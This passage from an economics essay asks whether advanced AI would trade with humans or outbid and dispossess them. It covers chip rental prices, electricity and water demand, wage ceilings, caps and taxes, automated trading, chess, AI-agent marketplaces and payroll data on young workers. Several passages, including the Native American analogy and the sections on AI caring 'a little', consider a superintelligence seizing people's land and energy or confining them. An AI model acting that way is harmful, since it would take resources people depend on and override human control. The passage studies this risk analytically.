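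The count cannot show that the army caused the change. The discovery of gold in California in 1848 and new railways made western land more valuable in the same decades, which would also have made seizure more attractive. Some of the treaties in the count were also not really trades. A small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota in 1835 without the authority of the Cherokee government, and in 1838 soldiers enforced it by driving the nation from its land. The count includes this treaty in the peaceful period. Many other tribes signed knowing what would happen if they refused. They were in the position of the valley's inhabitants, who can get no more than it would cost to remove them.

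Scholars conventionally credit American prosperity to abundant land and strong property rights. The economic historians Carlos, Feir and Redish object that this account relies on a "Pristine Myth" of empty, undeveloped country, when the land was already productive before settlers took it. Their objection matters to the argument about AI in two ways. Settlers often justified their claims by saying that Native people wasted the land, so a taker's belief that the owner is inefficient may be self-serving. And a society can protect its own members' property well while taking the property of people it doesn't count as members.

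Trade with Native Americans was probably safest where settlers depended on Native Americans' skills. A fur merchant needs the hunters to stay on their land and keep hunting, whereas a farmer wants the land for himself. This fits Grace's argument but shows its limit, because the hunters' skill stopped protecting them once newcomers wanted the land more than the furs.

The comparison with AI could understate or overstate the risk to people. Settlers and Native Americans had the same kind of minds and similar needs, and Native nations fought effectively for centuries. The difference in ability between people and a superintelligence would be much greater. But people build AI systems and have at least some influence over their goals, whereas Native Americans did not design the settlers.

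### An AI that cares a little

If an AI cares what happens to people, the gains from trading with them don't have to exceed the value of their land. Rob Harris took this position in 1999, replying to Assange in a thread where Bradbury also posted. Harris argued that the first superintelligences would be enhanced humans, who would choose their new motives from a human point of view, and that few humans would choose to grind up the rest. But he admitted that the original motives would have less influence each time these minds chose new ones.

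Some participants in the 2024 discussion criticised Yudkowsky for not answering Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has argued that superintelligences might care about people a little. A little could be enough if keeping people alive takes few resources, and the Arnault comparison can help show how few. By one reader's estimate, Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so he does give money to causes he likes.

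Keeping people alive could also cost much less than $77. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, which makes 800 gigawatts for everyone. On the scale where the Sun's whole output equals Arnault's fortune, that is less than a twentieth of a cent. Even if only a thousandth of the sunlight that an AI spared for crops ended up in people's bodies, the cost would be under 40 cents.

However, the AI has to care enough, and about the right thing. One reader argued that an AI might be willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival, but if it is taking the Earth apart, that person needs an artificial habitat that costs far more. Another feared an AI that cared a great deal about a distorted version of people and kept them permanently in pleasant confinement. Americans still keep millions of horses, mostly because they enjoy them, but the owners decide how many horses there are and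 where they live.

Christiano's argument and Ricardo's can support each other. If an AI cares enough about people, or fears its rivals enough, to leave people their land, it can gain from them only by trading. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* agrees that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have some guarantee of their safety, but that it can't provide that guarantee. An AI with no wish to rob anyone might still outbid people for land and electricity in an ordinary market, simply by being richer.

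## Whether machine time stays scarce and competes for what people need

A company can get electricity that households want by outbidding them. The answer to Smith and Newman's dispute depends on whether AI is limited by something only it needs, such as chip factories, or by energy and land, which people would have to bid for against machines. In 2026 the main limits were the time and money needed to make chips and build data centres, but the shortage still raised the price of things people buy.

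### What an hour of a chip costs

Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour, so the price of machine time is fairly easy to track. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a survey of more than 100 suppliers and customers, the hourly price of an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, even though most of the industry had expected the H100 to get cheaper because newer chips did the same work at lower cost.

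Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the hourly prices that 75 providers post for chips of different ages. These are the medians:

| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Earlier | $1.77 | $1.06 |

Each median covers whatever providers list that month, so part of the rise in the first row may come from more expensive chip models joining the group. But rents for a single model rose too. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a brief on figures from the price tracker Silicon Data, reports that Nvidia's newer B200 cost 28 per cent more to rent in November 2026 than in May.

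The market seemed to weaken in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* think some start-ups rented too many servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that SpaceX cut the rent on its Nvidia Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and that Anthropic returned chips.

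A few weeks of falling rents do not show that the shortage is over. Long contracts are better evidence of what companies expect. In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build, and he used $40 billion as the revenue it brings in each year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) compares his figures with the contracts that builders have disclosed:

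| | Per megawatt, per year |
|---|---|
| Revenue on contracts of three to six months | about $40 million |
| Revenue on recent three-year contracts | over $20 million |
| Revenue on five-year contracts | $9.7 to $18.7 million |
| Cost of building, spread over five years | $8.6 to $11.4 million |

The cheapest five-year contracts bring in little more than the cost of building. Customers may get some of the discount from the short-term price for committing early, and some contracts may date from before rents rose. But builders are unlikely to have accepted a quarter of the short-term price if they had expected that price to last five years. If rents fell from the top row to the lowest five-year figure, every wage ceiling would fall by about three quarters, even if AI did not improve.

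Builders are trying to end the shortage. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and $1.3 trillion of leases signed in 2026 by mid-October. They expect about 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner guesses 25. At Huang's price, 50 gigawatts would cost $2.5 trillion and 25 would cost $1.25 trillion. Ontiveros and colleagues add that the shortage could then move from data centres to chips. A chip shortage would still be the kind of limit that Smith's argument depends on.

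### Why answers get cheaper while chips get dearer

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of the tokens the chips produce plunged. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies charge.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score with AI on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year, and cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold.

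Rents for machine time can rise while answers get cheaper, because newer chips do more work per hour. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. If rents rose in proportion to those purchase prices, a wage ceiling of $20 an hour for a person competing with a P100 would fall to 55 cents against a GB300.

Newer hardware is also better suited to running AI agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier, before counting any gains from better programs.

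A shortage of the best machine time protects people only in work that needs the best machines, unless robot bodies are scarce as well. A better chip does not speed up some tasks, such as sitting with an old man while he eats. If a machine still makes two visits an hour and its hour costs more, a person can charge more for a visit. But an employer can use an older chip for slow work. The oldest chips in Sarı's index became 40 per cent cheaper to rent while the newest more than doubled in price.

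The 13-fold figure may overstate the fall in costs. A reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out that AI companies lose money, so customers may be paying less than their answers cost to produce. Phillips attributes part of the fall to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. But subsidies cannot explain most of it. Even if answering the exam questions in 2026 really cost five times the price, that cost would still have fallen about 145-fold in a year and a half.

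Another reader made the more important point that the figure covers only the cost of an answer, while a business also pays for retries, checking, and a person to approve the result. The reader expects the cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly. The wage ceiling depends on that cost, especially in tasks where machines have the smallest advantage over people. The figure comes from multiple-choice physics questions, which very few people are paid to answer.

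The price of a new level of AI performance also falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye find that it drops at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. The first year could therefore be by far the worst for a worker whose job AI has just learned to do.

The physical limits that Econlib expects to end cheap computing are further away than it suggests. It reasons that the smallest possible transistor gate is only about 140 times smaller than the spacing of gates on current chips. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and shrinking a transistor that much in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many into the same area. Smaller transistors also don't explain most of the recent fall in the price of AI, which Roodman and Bye find has fallen six times faster than the price of computing.

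Smith argued that demand would keep machine time valuable however much of it there was. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But those companies are buying ahead of customer demand, and Phillips reports that customers' use of AI surged while growth in their spending on it slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. If that continues, the rent of machine time will have to fall.

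### What AI already buys that people need

Smith's distinction between computing power and energy is less clear-cut than it looks. AI servers need large amounts of memory, and so do phones. SemiAnalysis found that first-quarter 2026 contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Phones use one kind and personal computers the other, so phone and computer makers had to bid against AI companies for supply.

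People don't starve for lack of a phone, though a casual labourer may use a cheap one to find work and get paid. The episode is still a small example of what Newman feared. Factories sold the memory to buyers who would pay more, without anyone taking anything from poor customers.

Electricity matters more. The International Energy Agency estimates in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Fifty new gigawatts running at full power would use 438 terawatt-hours a year, so the growth that Ontiveros and colleagues expect in 2027 alone could match what all data centres used in 2024. That would still be a small share of the world's supply, but much of the demand falls on a few grids.

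The effect on household bills seems to depend on whether a grid has power to spare. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, American states where demand grew fastest tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed costs. But PJM, a grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, ran short of spare power. Its independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that data centres, including some not yet built, had added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving enough power plants for one year. That is nearly $140 per resident, though businesses pay part of it. New plants should eventually bring the price down, but SemiAnalysis notes that AI has also driven up the price of gas turbines.

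Huang's figures show that data centres could outbid households for electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If it brings in $40 billion, it earns about $4.57 per kilowatt-hour, and even on the cheapest five-year contract it earns $1.11. American households pay less than 20 cents on average. At an industrial price of about 8 cents, electricity costs the data centre between 2 and 7 per cent of its revenue.

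So energy is not what makes machine time expensive now, which supports Smith. But if energy ran short, data centres would outbid households. A company that has already bought its chips would do better to pay a dollar a kilowatt-hour than to switch them off. A family might pay a dollar to keep the fridge running for a day, but few could heat a house at that price.

Land is much further from running out. A solar farm needs roughly 25 acres to supply an average of one megawatt, so running all 60 gigawatts under construction on solar power would take about 1.5 million acres, about a sixtieth of the land that once fed American horses and mules. The disputes are over particular sites near power lines or homes, and Phillips counts them among the issues that animated the November 2026 elections.

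Water follows the same pattern. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023. The country's farms draw that much for irrigation in less than four hours. A dry town whose wells supply a large data centre could still have a serious shortage.

### The energy a day's work takes

A new AI chip needs about 2,000 watts, counting its share of the cooling and other equipment, while the human body needs 100. (By SemiAnalysis's figures, a 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 GB300 chips.) But a chip and a person do different amounts of work in an hour, so it is more useful to compare the energy each needs to finish the same job.

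Two earlier prices, $3 for a physics calculation and $115 for a hard robot task, allow a rough estimate of the energy each used. If the whole price went on computing that earns between $1.11 and $4.57 per kilowatt-hour, the energy is the price divided by the earnings per kilowatt-hour.

A person's body uses about 100 watts, including at night and on weekends. Spread over 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to 0.44 kilowatt-hours for each hour worked. The average American uses about 9,000 watts when fuel, heating and making goods are counted, which comes to 39 kilowatt-hours for each hour worked.

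| Kilowatt-hours | Physics calculation (8 hours for a person) | Hard robot task (assumed half an hour for a person) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.7 to 2.7 | 25 to 104 |
| Person, body alone | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Person, living like an average American | 315 | 20 |

These figures are crude. They leave out the energy used to train the model, move the robot and grow food, as well as the fuel that power stations waste. They also assume that the price covers the cost. But in most cells, the gaps are wide enough to remain despite errors of that size.

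In physics, the machine already seems to use less energy than the physicist's body, and at most a hundredth of all the energy an American uses. At least for energy, this meets the condition under which Barnett expects wages to settle below the human cost of living. In the robot task, a person uses less energy than the machine, even counting everything an American uses. If the cost of the robot task falls to $12, as Playground projects, the machine would use about 3 to 11 kilowatt-hours, which is less than the American total but still far more than the body alone uses.

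The 315 kilowatt-hours in the last row matter only to someone willing to deprive the person of that energy. An unemployed physicist still eats and heats the house, so giving the calculation to a machine saves none of it and adds the machine's own consumption. As long as society supports people anyway, their work uses almost no extra energy. But an AI that would take people's resources for its own use would gain the 315 kilowatt-hours.

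### What caps and taxes would do to wages

Governments could restrict data centres in several ways, from the hard cap Senator Sanders wants to a tax on each hour of machine time. These restrictions would affect wages in considerably different ways.

Halting data centre construction in one state protects that state's land and power supply but does little for wages, because employers there can rent machine time elsewhere at the same price. Ontiveros and colleagues argue that American moratoriums have mattered less than people think. Making data centres pay for the power lines and plants they need would protect household electricity bills, but it wouldn't change what an employer will pay a carer.

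A tax on machine time helps human workers most when the scarcity Smith relies on has ended. Suppose hardware is so plentiful that the machine that makes two care visits an hour rents for its cost of $2 an hour. A human carer can then charge at most $1 a visit. A tax of $4 an hour raises the employer's cost to $6 and the carer's ceiling to $3, just enough to cover the upkeep assumed earlier. The same tax would not help the carer during a shortage. If the number of machines is fixed and customers already pay $40 an hour, they go on paying $40, the owners keep $36 after tax, and the carer's ceiling stays at $20.

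A worldwide cap on machine time could also raise the rent to $6. The extra $4 would go to the owners of the permitted machines, unless the government auctioned the permits.

A cap would hold up better than a tax as machines improved. If robots learned to make 20 visits an hour, a rent of $6 an hour would limit the carer to 30 cents a visit, and the government would have to raise its tax from $4 to $58 to restore the carer's $3. Under a cap, the rent would probably rise by itself, because the fixed number of machine hours would be doing more valuable work. The carer would still lose if robots improved much more at care than at other work.

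Both policies make machine-made goods more expensive. Raising the rent from $2 to $6 raises the price of the loaf of bread in the earlier example from 60 to 80 cents. The carer can then buy nearly four loaves with an hour's work, instead of fewer than two. But a pensioner with $20 a day can buy only 25 loaves instead of 33.

Noahpinion also mentions taxing AI's owners. A tax on their profits would leave the rent of machine time roughly unchanged, so it would not raise the wage ceiling, but the revenue could pay for the carer's bread directly. That makes it a better policy for people who cannot work but a poor way to keep people in jobs.

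### Which figures to watch

Comparing chip rents with the cost of building capacity is a better guide to scarcity than the rent of the newest chip alone, which can rise while every wage ceiling falls. If five-year contracts still earn well above that cost after the data centres now under construction open, something is stopping owners from adding machine time, as must happen in Smith's hopeful case. If rents settle near cost, Newman was right to doubt that any limit would last.

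Electricity's share of a data centre's revenue would show whether the main limit on machine time had become something people also need. The share is 2 to 7 per cent, so the main constraint is something other than electricity. A rise towards half would mean that data centres and households were competing seriously for the same power, and that Smith's condition no longer held.

To assess wages, researchers would need to know the full cost of a finished and checked job in the work that machines do worst, including the robot, the failed attempts and the supervision. If a care visit by a machine still costs $20 in ten years, carers can earn a living regardless of what machines charge for physics research. Researchers would also need to compare that $20 with the price of food, power and housing where the carer lives, because a carer whose rent has tripled may not be able to live on $20 a visit.

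## Whether people keep paid work where machines are already faster

Machines have traded shares and played chess faster than people for decades, so we can see what happened to people who did either for a living.

### Traders and trading programs

A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a light, and much longer to read a price and decide what it means. A trading program that responds in ten microseconds is at least 20,000 times as fast. Goldman Sachs had about 600 traders on its American share-trading desk in New York in 2000. By 2017 it had two, along with some 200 engineers who maintained the programs that did the rest of the trading. In 2015 the company that owns Chicago's main futures exchanges closed most of its trading pits, where people had shouted orders for more than a century. By then the pits handled about 1 per cent of its futures business.

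People who owned shares gained much more from automated trading than people who traded them for a living. Small American investors paid brokers tens of dollars per trade in the 1990s, but by 2020 they usually paid no commission.

An early laboratory experiment helps explain the difference. In a continuous double auction, the format most stock exchanges use, buyers and sellers can post offers at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as two offers meet. *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das and colleagues, 2001) was the first study to let people and software agents trade with each other in such an auction. The software consistently made significantly larger gains than the people. This surprised the researchers, because markets with only people or only software had captured nearly all the available gains. Ten years later, De Luca and Cliff ran similar experiments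 with newer programs in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, and the software again made larger gains than the people.

The people in these experiments still gained from trading because the researchers had given them something to trade. They were like shareholders, who may get a slightly worse price from a faster partner but are still better off than without a deal. A broker trades shares that belong to somebody else, and the owner can give that job to a program instead. Ricardo's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect shareholders to keep gaining from trade than to expect brokers to keep their jobs.

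People disagree about whether fast trading is good for everyone else. As Romero (2015) explains in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, defenders say it makes markets more efficient and shares easier to buy and sell. Critics fear that it makes markets unstable and puts investors who can't afford the equipment at a disadvantage. Laboratory results give the critics some support. In markets shared by people and software, prices settled closer to the efficient price when researchers slowed the software to a human pace.

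### Removing the reward for speed

An exchange normally handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer offers shares at $10, and news then makes them worth $10.05. The dealer rushes to withdraw the offer while other traders rush to accept it. Someone is always first, "even if by a nanosecond" (Budish, 2016), so everybody has a reason to keep buying faster equipment. In 2010 one company finished a $300 million cable that cut the round trip for a message between New York and Chicago from about 16 milliseconds to 13.

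Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed frequent batch auctions to end this race. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive within a short interval and match them together at a single price. They first suggested one second, then a tenth of a second in the 2015 version. The dealer would have until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. If several traders still wanted the shares, those willing to pay the most would get them, regardless of who had asked first.

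In a batch auction, being faster helps only when news arrives so late in the interval that the fast trader can respond before it closes and the slow one can't. If news is equally likely at any moment, the share of news for which this happens is the faster trader's lead divided by the length of the interval. Suppose one machine leads another by ten microseconds, and a machine leads a person, who has to read the news, by two minutes:

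| Faster trader's lead | Length of interval | Share of news for which the lead matters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 minutes | 0.1 seconds | all of it |
| 2 minutes | 1 hour | 1 in 30 |

The proposed auctions would therefore put slightly slower machines on nearly equal terms with the fastest, but would not help human traders. An interval long enough for people to respond would make everyone wait half an hour on average, which investors in shares are unlikely to accept. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders in batches every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. A customer booking next week's care visit could easily wait an hour. Batches are most likely to help people in work like this, where delay does little harm, but even there they only give people time to make an offer, which still has to be a good one.

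### Markets run by AI agents

Speed could start to matter in ordinary shopping too if AI agents do the buying. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, studies this in a simulated market. Some agents looked for Mexican restaurants or contractors on behalf of customers, and others answered for the businesses. The agents could search, ask questions, make offers and pay.

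The customers' agents chose whichever offer arrived first 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold. The effect was mildest when GPT-4.1 hired a contractor, choosing the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. A tutor who takes ten minutes to answer her own messages would have little chance in such a market against two rivals whose software answered at once.

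Taking the first of several equally good offers does a customer no harm, but the agents also seemed to accept bad ones. When the search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, customers represented by Claude Sonnet 4 gained 65 per cent less. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents that contacted more unsuitable businesses received more poor offers early on and accepted them. No people took part in the market, and the models are now more than a year old.

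Later studies suggest that agents compare options better when they see them together. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels and showed each pair in both orders. Five small models picked the hotel listed first at least 88 per cent of the time, but the other 23 responded to the hotels themselves. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) finds that AI shoppers still strongly favour options that come first. If agents nonetheless go wrong mostly when offers arrive one by one, a marketplace could hold offers until a deadline and then show them together, much as a batch auction does.

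Nobody has settled on a rule for who gets something that several AI agents want. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the existing standards for AI agents cover how an agent reaches a service, pays for it and proves its identity, but don't include such a rule. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) discusses batch auctions as a way to make agents compete on price instead of speed.

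The rules of a market determine whether a trader gains from thinking longer. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), AI merchants bid for customers over about 79 rounds, and letting the same model reason for longer often raised its profit by more than switching to another company's model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a negotiation tournament with a 90-second limit on each response, which put slow models at a disadvantage. One large model took about 92 seconds on average, and in one of its two roles it reached a deal on only 3 per cent of days. It still finished ahead of one opponent, because a day without a deal scored zero and that opponent lost money on average.

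Speed also doesn't make an agent a good trader. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people who know only their own costs or valuations soon find the price at which supply equals demand. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated his experiment with AI models as 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The efficient price was $2.00. These are the results after five rounds of trading:

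| Traders | Typical distance of prices from $2.00 | Share of possible gains captured |
|---|---|---|
| People in 1962 | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 72% |

The GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by only a cent at a time, and they closed an average of two to four deals a round when the efficient number was six. The software chose at random which agent went next, so none could gain by being quick. The agents' weak results shouldn't reassure human traders much, because employers could instead use much simpler programs like those of 2001, which already traded better than people.

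The most realistic test, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), used real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned, but participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

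Anthropic also secretly gave some participants a weaker model in parallel versions of the market. For the same item, a seller with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with the stronger model paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly 12 or 13 per cent of the price to either side. Turns were again random, so the difference came from bargaining skill, not response time. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair.

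People could therefore lose part of their gains from trade without noticing, even though the agents let them trade without spending time. Self-employed workers might also find it harder to attract any customers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares AI customers with people who had played the same market game. More of the AI customers took part, but they were much more likely to choose the same few sellers.

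### When a person improves a machine's answer

Many people hope to keep their jobs by working with AI instead of competing with it. That works only if the person adds something to what the machine can do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan reports that combinations worked best in creating content and in tasks where people alone outperformed AI alone.

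Adding a person can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 cases right, and a reviewer overrules it 15 times, correcting four mistakes but replacing 11 right answers with wrong ones. The total falls to 83. To improve the results, she has to correct more answers than she spoils, which gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI gets 99 cases right, a reviewer who corrects its only mistake but wrongly overrules it twice lowers the total to 98.

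The experiments predate the AI of 2026, which outperforms people in many more tasks. Unless people have become much better at recognising its mistakes, the average person checking its work probably adds less now than the review suggests.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more encouraging result from a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

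Doctors who are less accurate than an AI can still improve on its diagnoses by voting with it. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, two doctors are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each case has only two possible diagnoses, a majority vote is right 82.6 per cent of the time, which is better than the AI alone. But if the AI improves to 90 per cent, the vote is right only 86.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the AI's vote more weight would avoid this loss, but only because the two doctors could then never outvote it.

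Other AI systems could also replace the doctors. Three systems that are each right 80 per cent of the time would reach 89.6 per cent by majority vote if their mistakes were unrelated. The doctors' votes are worth paying for only as long as AI systems tend to make the same mistakes as one another. (Real doctors also examine and talk to patients, which a study of written cases leaves out.)

Passing work between a person and an AI can take enough time to cancel out what the person adds. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested AI as an adviser, a coach and a delegate in a bargaining game. The most capable model took more than 40 seconds to respond, too long for a live game, so the researchers used one that took about 11 seconds. Even that delay led players under time pressure to act on their own instead of following the AI's advice. The problem disappeared when the AI made the trades. Handing it the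 whole job was the easiest way to save time, even though the AI was slower than the players in this case.

### Chess since 1997

Chess has the longest record of people earning money at something after machines surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Kasparov could consider perhaps a few positions a second, but he lost the six-game match by only one point because he was much better at choosing which ones to consider. The ratio of their search speeds, many millions to one, is therefore a poor measure of how much good chess each could produce.

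For some years afterwards, a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their main skill was knowing which program to trust and where to make it search deeper. Programs are now so strong that a person who overrules them is more likely to spoil a move than improve it. In the top correspondence tournaments, which allow computers and give players days for each move, nearly every game now ends in a draw. People could improve a chess program's play for perhaps fifteen years.

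Leading chess players still earn a great deal. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, although a free program on a phone would have beaten both players. The organisers ban computer help and the audience wants to see two people compete, so the wage ceiling doesn't apply. Computers may have helped players by making chess easier to learn and follow. Chess.com had more than 200 million registered members by 2025, and many players earn money by teaching, commentating or broadcasting their games online.

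Work that consisted of finding the right move fared worse. Chess players used to break off long games overnight and analyse them with assistants, but tournaments ended this practice in the 1990s, partly because computers could do the analysis. Top players still hire other grandmasters to help them prepare, and these assistants now use programs to look for moves that will trouble a particular human opponent.

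Chess is a weak guide to other jobs because people pay to watch the contest, and hardly anybody ever bought good moves for their own sake. A company that pays an accountant wants correct accounts. Chess has also never employed many people, and probably only a few dozen players could live on prize money alone.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on ordinary jobs comes from American payrolls. The August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data on between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations, including software development and customer service, by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

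Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

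The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them losing or leaving their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where they mostly use it to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks more easily than knowledge they gain through experience.

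They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and some economists blame the higher rates for the drop in hiring. Others blame remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. Neither explains much of the gap in the payroll data. Young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates lowers that difference to 17.8 points, and adjusting for remote work lowers it to 15.2.

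Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a bigger difference, halving the figure to about 9 points. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, firms might be hiring fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be replacing knowledge that graduates learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

During the pandemic in 2020, occupations exposed to AI did unusually well, and by the middle of that year young workers in them had gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed occupations. They have since lost about 30 points, so a little under half of the fall only reversed the earlier gain. For 2022 to 2024, the gap is 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a national survey, a difference small enough to be chance. AI probably caused some of the fall in hiring, since the gap kept widening long after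 interest rates had peaked, but its share could be well under half.

Researchers also disagree about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, although their data leave out bonuses and overtime. Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, which compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They report a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth where people use AI heavily, concentrated among low earners, and no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

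The two findings on employment may be compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a sharp fall in their hiring could easily go unnoticed in occupation-wide figures. The findings on pay are harder to reconcile. A third analysis, by the Yale Budget Lab in October 2026, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without replacing the jobs.

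Salaries can hold steady even when the wage ceiling has fallen. Suppose a firm pays beginners $30 an hour, and AI becomes able to do their work for $15. The firm is unlikely to offer new graduates half of what their colleagues earn. It may stop hiring instead, and the average salary of those who remain won't fall. If AI had pushed the ceiling below the usual starting salary in some jobs, we would expect hiring to drop with little change in pay, though any other fall in demand for beginners could look the same.

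### Moving to other work

In all these cases, people could move to work that machines did not yet do. A trader could become a financial adviser, and a graduate who couldn't find a job in software could train as a nurse. In the payroll data, the two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, and the fall in those occupations alone would have cut the age group's total employment by about 6 per cent. Growth in other occupations made up for most of that, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

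This evidence therefore cannot show what people would earn if machines could do every kind of work. Jobs that machines can't do support wages even in occupations where machines are much faster. If a bookkeeper can earn $20 an hour making care visits, an employer who still wants a human bookkeeper has to pay about that much. If robots reduced the most a person could charge for a care visit to $1, the bookkeeper could no longer use the visits to bargain for better pay.

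But other jobs can also make the effect of machines on employment look worse than it is. A trader who can earn $50 an hour as an adviser will leave the trading desk before accepting $5. The fall from 600 traders to two therefore doesn't prove that nobody would have hired the other 598 at any wage. England's horses, too, could always have kept working at some wage. If people had no better jobs available, more of them might stay in their old occupations and accept whatever the wage ceiling allowed.
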